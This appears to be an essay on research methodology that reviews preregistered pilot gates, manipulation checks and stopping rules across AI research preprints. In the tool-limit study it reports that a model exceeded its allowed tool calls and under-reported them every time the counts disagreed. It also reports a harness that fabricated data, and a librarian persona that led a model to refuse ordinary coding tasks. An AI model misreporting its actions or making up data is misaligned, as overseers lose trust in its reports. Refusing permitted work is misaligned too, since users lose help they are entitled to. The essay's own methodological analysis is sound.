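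A gate that stopped every study with a similarity above 0.8 would stop many in which the arms express different ideas. Using the within-arm distance, measured between repeated runs of the same arm, as the baseline avoids an arbitrary threshold because it comes from the same prompts and embedding. If arms A and B have a similarity of 0.81 and repeated runs of each have a similarity of 0.95, the arms are clearly different.

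### Distinct outputs with the same outcome

Two conditions can pass the distinctness check and still score the same, because the bound only limits how large the gap in scores can be. Yuan and colleagues found the largest distance between two models on the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Both models very likely named Shakespeare, in which case they differed only in how they said it.

Formatting alone can make outputs easy to tell apart. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from the two web datasets, a classifier's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. The minimum distance implied by the bound fell from 0.75 to 0.45. If the laboratory's graders ignore formatting, the lower figure is relevant. Before measuring distance, the laboratory should therefore strip anything that can't affect the score.

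Language models can also describe how two arms differ, which helps a team judge whether the difference is relevant. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts and had another language model list the differences between their replies. They then had a judge test each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared in either reply and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model.

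Most differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were stylistic. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the older one, and also used more headings and equations. The difference in table use alone puts the distance between the versions at 0.13 or more. That makes a ten-point gap in scores possible, but more frequent tables are no reason to expect one.

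Another pair consisted of a Qwen model and a copy trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly described the copy as giving harmful advice. When this description applied, it always identified the right model, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so the behaviour could account for a gap of at most 3.4 points on a score averaged over all prompts. Studying this behaviour would require prompts about money. The copy's replies were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 496 for the original, so a classifier could probably have told the two apart by length alone.

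A distinctness check would have passed the third pair even though its arms did not differ in the way the study needed. Researchers had trained a copy of Google's Gemma model to assume that its user was female. Neither of the two methods that Kempf and colleagues tested detected this trait, because the copy never expressed it in reply to these prompts. Both did detect that the copy's replies were shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training.

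### Manipulation checks

Psychologists guard against this with a *manipulation check*, which tests whether a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. In a study of whether anxiety impairs memory, for example, the researchers first confirm that the group they tried to make anxious is more anxious than the other.

For the single-author preprint *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) preregistered such a check in an experiment with garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a misreading they later have to abandon. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted" until "ran" rules that out. Ding found that the abandoned reading still influenced how language models handled later sentences. To test the cause, he added an opening sentence that should strengthen the misreading, such as one saying that the man has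 been tracking the deer. In the comparison condition, the man and the deer were doing unrelated things.

To pass the check, the manipulation had to strengthen the models' expectation of an object after "hunted" in over 70% of the 87 sets of sentences. The expectation rose on average in all 11 models, but in only 48% to 64% of the sets, so the check failed in every model. This was unlikely to be chance, since in nine of the models a 95% interval for the share of sets lies entirely below 70%. Ding calls the confirmatory test "uninformative by its own criterion".

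The added sentences did make the word "ran" more surprising relative to a version with a comma, which prevents the misreading, so a general distinctness check might have passed. In 10 of the 11 models, one measure of the later influence also differed between the two conditions. But the cause of that difference is unclear, because the added sentences had not reliably strengthened the intended expectation. Checking that expectation required only the first part of each garden-path sentence, so a team could use this check as a gate before measuring any effect on later text.

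A manipulation that works in the pilot may stop working in the main run. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a preprint on groups of language-model agents, used an instruction meant to raise protective language to more than 1.2 times its usual level. The instruction achieved this in the pilot, but the ratios in the four cells of the main experiment were 0.74, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.17. The same instruction had worked well on a Llama model in earlier studies, so the effect seems to depend on the model. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) also found that models differ in whether they act out an assigned persona. A team that changes models after the pilot should repeat the check and also include it in the main run.

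*Alignment Backfire* reports all its results and treats the failed check as a finding, while acknowledging that the mechanism behind the behaviour remains unclear. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a preprint on deception by language models, adopted a similar policy after suppressing one comparison. It now reports the comparison despite the failed manipulation check, but doesn't use it as evidence about the manipulation. This policy is sensible for data a team already has.

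*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026), a preprint on how a small model represents the effects of actions, reports that a planned test was cancelled when the manipulation of the model's behaviour failed. The preprint uses separate labels for a hypothesis that failed a fair test, one that an earlier failure left untested, and one that the available data could not test. Such labels make readers less likely to mistake a cancelled experiment for a negative result.

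### Checking a human benchmark before simulating it

The same problem can arise in the standard a model is compared against. Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate participants in experiments, and they often validate a simulation by showing that the treatment has about the same effect on simulated participants as on human ones. If the treatment has almost no effect on humans, a simulation that ignores it will also pass.

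Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, a preprint, propose checking for this before running the simulation. Let $b_H$ be the human effect, $SE_H$ its standard error and $\delta$ the largest acceptable difference between the human and simulated effects. A fixed prediction of zero passes the equivalence test whenever

$$|b_H| + 1.645\,SE_H < \delta.$$

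In that case, a pass can show that the simulation's effect is close to the human one, but not that the simulation responds to the treatment. The margin $\delta$ must also exceed $1.645\,SE_H$, because otherwise the human data are too imprecise for any independent simulation to pass. A benchmark with two equal groups needs about 136 people in each group to meet this requirement for a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 540 for a margin of 0.10.

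Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's published predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. GPT-4 passed on 58 of them at a margin of 0.20, but a prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58 (72%). The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments, since a simulation with no response would have produced only about 1.6 such passes.

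They also simulated two experiments in which people learn how many others support action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of the four preregistered comparisons of people's intentions, but a prediction of zero would have passed all four. The human results were already public, so the team could have checked this before making the 50,906 scored model calls. A more informative preregistered control tested whether participants who had most underestimated public support revised their beliefs most, as they should. The model's simulated participants did so in both experiments, but in the one where the preprint compares average changes in belief, the simulated change was only about a fifth as large as the human one.

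Under the protocol, researchers start with the intended use and the margin, then calculate both limits, and only then run the simulation. Afterwards, they add controls for the specific claim and report every outcome. The limits don't have to lead to a hard stop. A team that only wants to predict a negligible effect can use a benchmark near zero, but showing a response requires a different benchmark or a control like the one on beliefs. Shao and colleagues added the zero-prediction check after seeing the climate study's results, so they have not yet shown how well it works as a gate.

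Passing the check isn't always strong evidence either. In one of their examples, a result of zero narrowly fails at the chosen margin, but a simulation with no response would still pass 43% of the time. Researchers can calculate this probability in advance and choose a stricter margin if it is too high.

### When sameness is the finding

Sometimes a laboratory hopes to find no difference between its conditions. It may want to replace model A with a compressed copy that costs less to run, or confirm that an outside provider is serving the model it advertises. Stopping because the outputs are too similar would then end the study when the pilot points to the hoped-for result. The team needs to plan an equivalence test instead and set its bounds before the pilot.

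Exact matching can settle this test without any grading. Suppose A and its compressed copy give identical outputs on 384 of 400 tasks. At 95% confidence, the true mismatch rate is at most about 6%, so their success rates differ by no more than about six points, which is within the laboratory's ten-point bound. To get a more precise figure, the laboratory needs to grade only the 16 tasks on which the outputs differ, which takes 32 verdicts instead of 800.

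When random variation makes exact matches rare, the laboratory has to grade the outputs and run the usual equivalence test on the scores. A classifier's failure to beat chance can't replace that test, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o would then have counted as equivalent based on the small classifier's results.

The original comparison of A and B falls between these cases, because the laboratory values a reliable finding of no difference as much as finding a winner. If nearly all the outputs match exactly, the pilot has provided that finding, and the laboratory can choose the cheaper version. If a detector fails to find a difference, the laboratory doesn't know whether the versions are equivalent. It should test the detector on a known difference, or train the two versions to differ more if its question is about the training methods.

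A claim of equivalence also depends on the validity check, because a broken browser tool can make every output match.

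## Studies that obeyed their gates

Most medical teams whose pilots missed a criterion still wanted a main trial. Five AI preprints from 2026 describe failed checks that did stop at least some of the work. In one, the gate stopped work on the first model, but a later model passed it and the study still got an ambiguous result. Each preprint has a single author who set the pass marks, ran the pilot and judged the outcome, so readers mostly have to trust the author's account of the order of events.

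### A copying task that missed its mark by two points

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests methods that read a language model's internal activity and use it to choose an intervention. In one task, the prompt pairs three keys with three values, such as A with red, B with blue and C with green, and later repeats a key. After "B", the model should continue with "blue". Erramilli planned to find the attention heads behind this copying, switch off different combinations of them and see which methods best predicted the damage.

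An intervention can't damage copying in a model that can't copy, so the gate required the unedited model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rank the right value above the other two on at least 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, and the run stopped before Erramilli had opened any attention or intervention results.

A shortfall of two points could be due to chance. The score is consistent with a check of 128 or 512 prompts, among other sizes. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score this low about 19% of the time on 128 prompts and about 3% of the time on 512.

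Erramilli did not lower the mark. The second version instead defined in advance which prompts would count, using the margin

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{right value})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[P(\text{wrong value 1})+P(\text{wrong value 2})]}.$$

To be eligible, a prompt needed a margin of at least log 4, meaning the model gave the right value at least twice the combined probability of the two wrong ones. Of 3,072 new prompts, 2,612 (85%) met this threshold and passed some technical checks. The study used 1,536 of them, chosen by a rule that did not depend on their scores.

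The new version can't fail on accuracy, because only prompts the model gets right are eligible. But its results apply only to prompts on which the model already clearly favours the right value, and only to its choice among three candidates. When the model could continue with any word, it produced the right one on 24.45% of the unfiltered prompts. The study can show which heads help the model choose the right value over two alternatives, but not how the model comes to write that value or why it does worse on the excluded prompts.

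Within those limits, the second version worked. Switching off eight selected heads lowered the margin by 3.45 on average, compared with 0.17 for matched control heads. The model got 93% of the first version's prompts right, so that version would probably have found something similar, and this may have been a false stop. The stop required a new protocol and new prompts, but it meant that Erramilli wrote the eligibility rule without having seen any intervention results, and so could not have adjusted it to favour them.

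Another test in the same preprint had no hard stop and went ahead after the model failed its gate. The task was to choose attention heads in GPT-2 small whose removal would weaken the model's preference for the right name in a sentence by a target amount. The unedited model had to complete 90% of the sentences correctly, and at least 75% for every sentence template. It scored 86.7% overall and 57.8% on the worst template. The favoured method came 22.6% closer to the target than its main rival, but removing no heads, which wasn't among the options, would have come closer still.

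The follow-up corrected both faults. The model now completed 97.7% of sentences correctly, and removing nothing became an option. But Erramilli chose the only target at which earlier estimates had favoured the method over both its rival and doing nothing. The method won there, with 10.9% less error than doing nothing. In a later analysis at half that target, it had 46.2% more error than doing nothing. The preprint discloses all of this, so readers can see how narrow the win is. If the failed check had stopped the first run, that run's results could not have influenced the choice of target.

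### A causal stage that never opened

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tests whether a language model reuses an internal operation across different sets of symbols. For example, a model can step forwards or backwards through the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan measures how the model's internal activity differs between "next" and "previous" for a number, then adds that difference to its activity for a letter. If the operation carries over, the answer should change from the next letter to the previous one.

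This intervention makes sense only where the model can already do both operations. Shan tested this with 720 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave the exact answer required only 61% of the time. Only 11 of 36 behaviour cells (groups of prompts) and 33 of 144 pair cells passed. The model had clearly failed the strict gate, so Shan did not run the planned causal stage, which would have used a blinded analysis.

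The redesigned study separately judged 36 candidates, each combining one prompt wording, one pair of symbol sets and one change of operation. To qualify for the intervention, a candidate needed at least 14 correct answers out of 16 in each of four conditions, among other requirements. Candidates that did not qualify stayed in the correction for multiple tests with a p-value of 1, so excluding them from the intervention did not make it easier for the others to reach significance.

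Shan ran this design on two separate sets of data. In the first, 12 candidates qualified and five passed the causal test. In the second, six qualified and three passed. Only one candidate, the step from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, passed both times. The intervention moved the model about 55% of the way to the new answer. However, adding the difference for a wrong operation moved it about 29%, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the operation.

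The new eligibility rule can cause false stops too. If the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each answer right, it meets the mark in all four conditions only about 39% of the time. Chance may partly explain why half as many candidates qualified in the second set. One candidate that passed only the second time was the same step between numbers and letters, with a different prompt wording. Its p-value there (0.000183) was slightly smaller than the winner's (0.000198), but Shan followed the plan and did not interpret it.

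The gates saved a modest amount of computing. Testing all 36 candidates would have taken up to about 80,000 interventions and controls per dataset, while the second dataset needed 12,768 for the six that qualified, all on one consumer graphics card. The gates were more useful for excluding uninterpretable results from tasks the model could not do.

### An agent that never got stuck

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studies how often agents collapse in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent collapses when it sends at least five nearly empty replies in a row without using a tool. In the retail tasks, one agent collapsed in 6.5% of episodes when the simulated customer wrote in English and 13.1% when the customer wrote in Chinese. The other agents never collapsed in either language, so the evidence for a language difference came from a single model. Chen planned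 to repeat the comparison on airline tasks and to add an agent from another vendor.

The added agent did not collapse in any of its 120 pilot episodes, so Chen dropped that arm, as the registered stopping rule required. This halved the experiment to 1,200 episodes. The preprint still lists the change as a deviation from the plan because the decision came after the pilot data.

In the part that did run, the original agent collapsed in 9.7% of airline episodes with English-speaking customers and 4.3% with Chinese-speaking ones. This reversed the retail result, so the language effect does not hold across task domains. It is still unknown whether the effect appears in another vendor's model.

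Running the dropped arm would probably not have settled that. An agent that never collapses can't show whether switching languages reduces collapses. But having no collapses in 120 episodes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Suppose the pilot was split evenly between the languages and the agent collapsed in 2% of episodes with Chinese customers and never with English ones. The pilot would have had no collapses about 30% of the time, yet a main run with 600 episodes per language would very likely have detected the difference.

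After the check failed, Chen would have done better to pilot agents from several other vendors and keep one that sometimes collapsed. The finding would then apply only to agents prone to collapsing, but Chen could have tested it on a second model.

The stopping rule covered only headroom, but the retail experiment had a more serious validity problem. τ-bench's reward function writes the reference solution into the database to compute the correct final state, and never restores the state the agent left. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which never reads the database again, but Chen's software did, so it found the reference solution regardless of what the agent had done. Replaying the recorded actions for all 4,320 episodes lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and moved the top-scoring agent to third place.

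Testing with an empty submission would have exposed this fault before the first real episode, because an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. The fault did not affect the collapse counts, which don't use the database.

### What a gate of three standard deviations misses

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* examined whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller. Its pilots had to clear the three-standard-deviation gate described earlier, with at least three seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers). Four ideas reached a pilot, and none went on to full-scale experiments. The pilots took about 4.4 hours in total.

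For one of them, the preprint translates the gate into a test statistic of at least 4.5 with three seeds per arm. If both arms are equally noisy and the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of passing is as follows:

| True effect, in standard deviations between seeds | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 85% |

A true effect of three standard deviations therefore fails more often than it passes. An effect has to be about 4.7 standard deviations to pass 80% of the time. Much of the problem is that there are too few seeds. With ten per arm, an effect of two standard deviations would pass the same threshold about half the time.

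These misses matter more when scores vary more between seeds. That pilot measured what share of a model's weights could be deleted before its predictions became 2% worse. The physics method was predicted to reach 55–75% but reached 5.4%, compared with 5.1% for its main rival and 5.8% when the weights were left unchanged before deletion. Scores varied so little between seeds that a lead of about one percentage point over the rival would have passed, so the gate missed nothing useful here. On a measure that varied by five points between seeds, even a gain of 20 points would often fail.

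The gate can also pass effects that are large but useless. Another pilot made the model ignore words beyond a certain distance. It beat one baseline by 8,989 standard deviations, but only because that baseline had badly damaged the model's predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12,858 for the baseline, 46 for the physics method and 24 for the unmodified model. The team shelved the idea under a separate rule that perplexity could rise by at most 5%. A limit like that, based on what users would notice, is a better pass mark than a multiple of the noise.

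In a third pilot, the strength of the result depended heavily on which source of noise it was measured against. The pilot checked whether two properties of a model's layers were correlated, and found a correlation of 0.523, above the pass mark of 0.40. The test statistic was 177.6 when measured against the variation between seeds, but the correlation was only 2.66 standard deviations from zero when measured against the variation between layers, which would have missed the three-standard-deviation mark.

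The check passed on the first calculation, but the author later found that 84% of the text positions behind one of the two properties were filler. Without them, the correlation was 0.047. Extra seeds could not have revealed this, because they all used the same faulty data.

The correction also removed one of the two reasons for shelving the distance idea, though the rise in perplexity alone was enough. Of the 18 studies the programme has concluded, 17 were negative. Most of the ideas may be wrong, but a gate that stops five out of six effects of two standard deviations would also produce many negative results.

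### A gate on the model but not on the probe

*Before the Choice* describes a study that first stopped for the right reason but later ran a test whose results could not be interpreted. The models read a description of a small network of paths and choose between two starting actions, A and B. The study was meant to test whether a model's internal activity just before it answers contains information about where the rejected path would have led.

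The gate tested whether a model understood the task by requiring it to choose correctly at least 70% of the time on simple networks. The first model got 9 out of 16 right, so the author ran none of the planned experiments on it. Even with only 16 questions, a model choosing at random would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would fail about 8% of the time. Two larger models also failed their screening. Google's Gemma-4-31B then got 60 out of 60, and the study went ahead with it.

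The hypothesis failed its preregistered test, which measured whether a probe could identify a point on the rejected path from six candidates, in pairs of related networks. The probe got both members right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing. A simple baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%.

Later diagnostics showed that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. It would probably have failed whether or not Gemma represented the rejected path, so the null result does not settle whether Gemma did. The model had passed the competence gate, which showed that it could do the task, but nobody had shown that the probe could read the answer.

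This mistake cost little, since computing for the whole project came to about US$4.24. But it used up the sealed test set of 4,800 networks, which the author could open only once. Testing whether the probe could read a printed label would have needed only the development data already collected.

The redesigned study added positive controls, and the probe failed the first one. After the author added data and chose a different layer of the model, the probe identified the known item 88.6% of the time and picked the correct continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. For the rejected path it was right 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This near-chance result is better evidence than the original null because the same probe had detected similar information elsewhere. It is still exploratory and applies to one model and one kind of probe.

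The author decided not to run a final confirmatory test. With about 600 groups of networks, the test would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true two-point advantage for the probe. A null result would have been only about 1.5 times as likely without that advantage as with it. No pass mark required the author to stop, but the decision was sound because the most likely result, a null, would have provided little evidence either way.

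### What nobody can learn from a stopped study

Nobody can say for certain which stops were false, because these reports can't show what the unrun experiments would have found. Shan's original causal stage might have revealed the same transfer sooner, and Chen's extra agent might have collapsed in its next episode. The copying task provides the best evidence because a second version ran, but that version used only prompts the model had already got right.

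The published cases are also a biased sample, because teams that stop after a failed pilot often have nothing to publish. These studies had other results to report, such as a successful second version or a finding from the remaining arms, so counting them would overstate how often a repair works. The compression programme partly avoids this bias by keeping a permanent list of its attempts, including the abandoned ones, but it covers only one person's projects and one unusually strict gate.

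Outsiders also can't fully check that these authors obeyed their gates. Erramilli and Shan kept their plans in private records, which only the author can use to confirm the order of events. If researchers publicly registered the pass mark before the pilot and added their decision afterward, readers could count the stopped studies as well as the finished ones.

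## Gates that were amended, overrun or tripped by accident

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* describes a four-person team that changed its plan after a failed check instead of stopping. The team asked whether a persona, a short biography in a model's instructions, changes the code the model writes. They compared no persona with three personas: a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 12 coding tasks five times under each condition, for 480 completions in all.

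The team had five gates, most of which respond to something that had gone wrong in its own earlier attempts:

| Gate | Requirement | Related earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Scope | The models match a locked list | A run used six models instead of two |
| 1. Signature | The lead researcher signs a complete plan at least 24 hours before the run | One plan was signed on the day of data collection, another never |
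| 2. Difficulty | Baseline pass rates fall within a set band | A run went ahead with tasks at the ceiling or floor |
| 3. Variance | The number of runs follows from the measured variation | A study with too little power returned a null |
| 4. Conduct | Settings stay fixed, nobody reads answers during collection, and every answer is logged | A trial harness produced made-up data that matched the expected result |

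At Gate 2, both models scored near the ceiling on tasks the team considered fair, and in the main run they averaged 0.92 and 0.97 without a persona. As written, the gate blocks a run if its tasks fall outside the required band. The team decided it could reach the band only by making the tasks artificially hard, so before the main run it signed an amendment that demoted correctness from a main outcome to a background measure.

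Answer length could still vary. With the minimalist persona, Opus wrote 30% fewer characters and GPT-5.5 wrote 25% fewer. With the thorough persona, Opus wrote 16% more. The cause is less certain, because the minimalist's biography describes his code as usually shorter than his teammates', and the models may simply have followed that description.

The study could not settle whether a persona improves correctness, because Opus could gain at most eight points and GPT-5.5 at most three. No persona raised either model's score, but that is weak evidence against a benefit. The team acknowledges this and claims only that it saw no improvement under these conditions.

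Scores could still fall, however, and with the librarian persona Opus dropped from 0.92 to 0.67. Twelve of its 60 replies contained no code, and in one of them it offered to find the user some books instead. A hard stop on the whole study would have prevented this finding, which is a good argument for applying a headroom gate to each claim separately. The finding needs to be repeated, because the team decided how to count refusals after seeing them, and all 12 came from three tasks. When the team allowed for differences between tasks, the difference in how personas affect the two models' correctness was no longer significant ($p = 0.12$).

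The amendment was reasonable because it gave up a claim that the tasks could not test. Widening the difficulty band to include 0.92 and 0.97 would have kept that claim, but at the expense of the protection the gate provided. The gates still missed a validity problem. A later audit found that one task's prompt revealed what its hidden tests checked.

### A check missing from the scoring software

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether a false claim from another AI agent influences a model more when it arrives before the model has formed its own answer. Claude Opus 5 answered 53 factual questions under nine conditions, in 1,908 trials. In some conditions it could search the web, open pages and run code, with up to eight tool calls, while in others it could only search, up to three times.

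These limits were part of the treatment, so the registered plan included a gate on them. The gate required that fewer than 5% of trials in each condition exceed the limit, both by the model's own count and by a count from the transcripts. All conditions passed by the model's count. By the transcript count, 15.5% of trials exceeded the limit, and eight of the nine conditions failed. The two counts disagreed in 579 trials, and the model reported too few calls in all of them.

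Under the registration, Liu could not run any hypothesis tests after a failed gate. But the scoring program, which Liu had frozen before registration, didn't include the transcript count, so it recorded a pass and computed every test before Liu checked the transcripts. Liu reported all the results, labelled them exploratory and disclosed the breach of the plan.

When the false claim came first, the model adopted it in 54.2% of trials with search only, compared with 4.2% with all the tools. The overruns can't explain this gap, which was the main result. Even if the model had adopted the claim in all 40 search-only trials that went over the limit, and in none of the 40 overrunning trials with all the tools, excluding those 80 trials would still leave rates of about 44% and 5%.

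The result on timing is less secure. With search only, adoption fell by 23 points, to 31.6%, when the claim arrived after the model had recorded its own answer. In the worst case, removing the overruns would shrink that drop to about seven points. The prompts also differed in length and wording, which may explain some of the drop.

Publishing the results was better than withholding them, because the tests had already been run and the worst-case calculation is informative. But the results should stay labeled exploratory, even though the main gap looks solid. If researchers could restore confirmatory status whenever a gate failure seemed harmless, they would end up demoting only the results they didn't like.

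Liu could have prevented this failure. The limits were only instructions in the prompt, and the software let the model exceed them. At the observed rate, a pilot of 40 trials would have had about six overruns. Liu plans a replication in which the software enforces the limits.

### Three timeouts and an "invalid" stage

In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) studied whether two OpenAI models turn a written theory into more similar programs when the theory is written as labelled instructions instead of prose. The models produced 320 programs. The first stage tested how each program responded when one input changed, and the second changed two inputs at once.

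Each stage had 13 validity checks. The second stage passed 12 and failed the one that required all 320 samples to be valid and to finish on the first attempt. All the samples were valid, but three of the 640 runs timed out before reading any program, because the computer took more than 30 seconds to verify a timestamp on one of the study's own records. Panossian repeated the three runs, and they finished normally.

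The software labelled the stage invalid. Under the registered plan, a run that fails an integrity or execution rule is invalid and cannot support any scientific conclusion. But the preprint reports the stage as a valid test that did not support the hypothesis. It is inconsistent about whether the plan allowed this, because it equates the first-attempt rule with a condition whose failure invalidates a run under the plan, yet elsewhere says that all such conditions were met.

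The data are probably sound. No language model was involved at this point, and rerunning a program gives exactly the same output, as Panossian confirmed for the three repeated samples. Panossian also repeated the runs before analysing the second stage, so its results could not have influenced the decision to repeat them.

The argument for enforcing a stop is that researchers can always find a reason why a failure did not matter. In this study they had little incentive to do so, because both stages had to succeed and the first had already failed. Only 19 of 108 criteria passed across the two stages. But the second stage produced the study's one notable positive result, and readers who accept that stage as valid will give the result more weight.

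A rule that fails a stage for a single timeout is also badly designed. If timeouts occurred independently at the average rate for both stages (three in 1,280 runs), a stage of 640 runs would finish without one only about 22% of the time. The timeouts came while the computer was slow, so the true chance of finishing without one may be higher, but a rule this strict will often stop sound studies.

Panossian recommends that future plans include a limited retry policy for infrastructure failures. For example, a plan could allow one repeat for up to 1% of runs, but only if the failure occurs before the run reads any data, the repeat uses the same files, and the authors report every retry. Without such a policy, the authors should stop if the official verdict is a failure. They can publish the data and explain why they trust it, but they should report the stage as invalid under its own rules.

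Panossian had obeyed earlier accidental stops in the same project. The team seals its plan before a public random number decides which format goes where, and it had abandoned three earlier sealed plans. In one attempt, the computer went to sleep and missed the deadline for fetching the number. In another, all 320 model calls had finished when a check showed that the next command could not run. Panossian discarded those attempts without computing any results and started again. Strict obedience was practical because the successful attempt took less than 18 hours from seal to final analysis.

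### Failed hypotheses and a second registration

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how language models' confidence changes when a user questions their answers. Tran registered two hypotheses for the pilot. The first was that, after misleading pressure, a probe of the model's internal activity would be a better predictor of whether its answer was right than its stated confidence. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and it missed both registered thresholds. The second was that stated confidence would rise under such pressure, but it fell by 0.17.

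Tran continued without either hypothesis, as the plan had specified in advance for this outcome. The pilot had tested the hypotheses rather than the design, so its failure was no reason to doubt the measurements. Tran labels everything that followed as exploratory, except for two later studies with their own registrations.

One of the exploratory findings was that asking again rarely corrects a wrong answer. Of 81 errors that had survived one repeat of the question, further repeats corrected two and a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. For the two later studies, Tran set the models, questions, messages and pass mark before collecting new answers. The claim would fail for a model if any message that didn't supply the answer corrected at least 15% of that model's persistent errors. None of these messages reached 15% on any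 of the four models.

That pass mark was easier to meet than it looks, because one model had only 61 persistent errors and a message with a true repair rate of exactly 15% would fall below the mark more than half the time. Tran later tested about 300 new errors on each of two models. The intervals for repeated questions, fresh chats and an option to abstain now lay well below 15%. The intervals for a fourth message, which invited an answer without supplying one, still reached 16%.

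Another result shows why confirmation needs new questions. The probe's reading rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had fitted the probe on the same questions. Because all 24 results shared this flaw, their agreement was not strong replication. On questions not used for fitting, the pattern clearly held for only two of the six models tested.

Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, registered a second run because the first could not test its main hypothesis. The benchmark asks models for numbers in Norwegian law, such as a tax rate or an age limit, on a given date. Nicolaysen expected models to give more outdated answers for values that took effect after their training data ended. The first run used five models. Two had no stated cutoff date, and a third, Claude Opus 5.5, had training data up to June 2026, which left few newer values to ask about. Claude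 Haiku 4.5 had the earliest cutoff, but the scorer could not interpret 94% of its answers.

Most of this was visible before the main run. Nicolaysen could have counted the questions on each side of every model's cutoff without calling any model. At Haiku's failure rate, about 19 of the 20 answers in the pilot would have been unreadable. The scorer had passed a check on 800 synthetic answers, but synthetic answers could not show whether real models would follow the format.

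The list of models for the first run had appeared publicly only after the local analysis. For the second run, Nicolaysen published the plan before making any calls and chose models by a criterion stated in advance. With eight models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values after the cutoff (interval 7.7 to 28.9), which supported the hypothesis under the registered rule.

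A new registration made the hypothesis testable, but a registered sensitivity analysis then cast doubt on the result. The main analysis counts an answer as outdated if it matches any earlier value. Values that took effect later tend to have more earlier values to match, so the measure may not be fair to both groups. When only the most recent different value counted, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval of −3.6 to 12.7. Nicolaysen therefore does not consider the support for the hypothesis robust.

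Haiku's answers were still 93% uninterpretable in the second run, so the redesign had not repaired that fault.

### Registering in stages

The persona team needed an amendment because its plan did not say what to do about easy tasks. Staged preregistration reduces this problem. Researchers first register the pilot, its pass marks and how they will respond to each possible failure. After the pilot, but before collecting any main data, they register the final design. They also disclose every pilot they ran and every prompt or model they tried.

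Vaccaro's sample rules for headroom have this if-then form, and the persona team could have written a similar one:

> If the baseline scores above 0.90, replace the tasks once. If it is still above 0.90, drop the hypothesis about correctness and continue with length.

Under this rule, the plan would have led to the same decision, and readers would not have to judge whether the team had changed its mind for convenience.

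If-then rules can't cover every fault. Nobody would have predicted that a slow timestamp check would invalidate a stage. For surprises, the plan can at least name who decides and which kinds of change they may approve. It also has to limit the number of attempts, because a team that could replace the tasks as often as it liked could keep searching for a set that favoured its hypothesis.

### Confirming on the next model

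A team can also commit to repeating its main test on the first suitable model released after registration, since nobody can have adjusted the prompts to a model that does not exist yet. If the effect is absent in the new model, a team testing at the usual 5% level will wrongly confirm it in the predicted direction only 2.5% of the time, however many prompts it tried on older models.

A failed confirmation is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a real effect carries over to 70% of new models and the test has 80% power when it does. The confirmation then succeeds about 57% of the time if the original effect is real. A success is strong evidence because it is about 23 times as likely with a real effect as with a false one, but a failure is only about 2.3 times as likely with a false effect as with a real one. The persona study illustrates how an effect can fail to carry over,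 since one of its two models often acted like a librarian and the other never did.

The new model should first pass the same validity and headroom checks as the old models, or the confirmation may also be undecidable. The team also needs a rule for choosing the model, such as the next general-purpose release from a named company, and should report any model it skips. The test questions have to stay private until the confirmation is finished, because the new model could otherwise have trained on them. Liu took a similar precaution, withholding 1,151 files with answers in them until data collection ended.

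### What software can enforce

A rule in a document depends on somebody remembering it, but the persona study used software to check its list of models against the locked list and abort the run if the number was wrong. A chat request to add a model counted as a proposed amendment and needed a new signature. The agent running the experiment made no model calls until that signature was in place, and it halted again when a setting did not match the signed plan. Both models had rejected the planned temperature, which controls how random their answers are, so the team signed a second amendment.

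Liu's case shows that software enforces only the checks someone has programmed. The safest arrangement is a separate program that runs all the gates and withholds the data from the hypothesis tests until every gate has passed. Before the pilot, the team can run it on deliberately bad data to confirm that each gate fails when it should.

Someone who controls the software that enforces a gate can still bypass the gate. Panossian's registered analysis program would not run on a stage marked invalid, so Panossian ran the analysis outside the approved launcher. The records include a field showing that the registered procedure was bypassed. Such software does make an override harder to hide, though. Protection would be stronger with an outside host, such as a registry that releases the test data only after the gates pass.

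### Rules for amendments, repeat pilots and publication

These cases suggest different responses to different failures:

| What failed | Can the study continue? | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom for one outcome | Yes, if the team drops that claim before the main run | Confirmatory for the other outcomes |
| Delivery of the treatment | Not as designed | Exploratory, until a repaired study collects new data |
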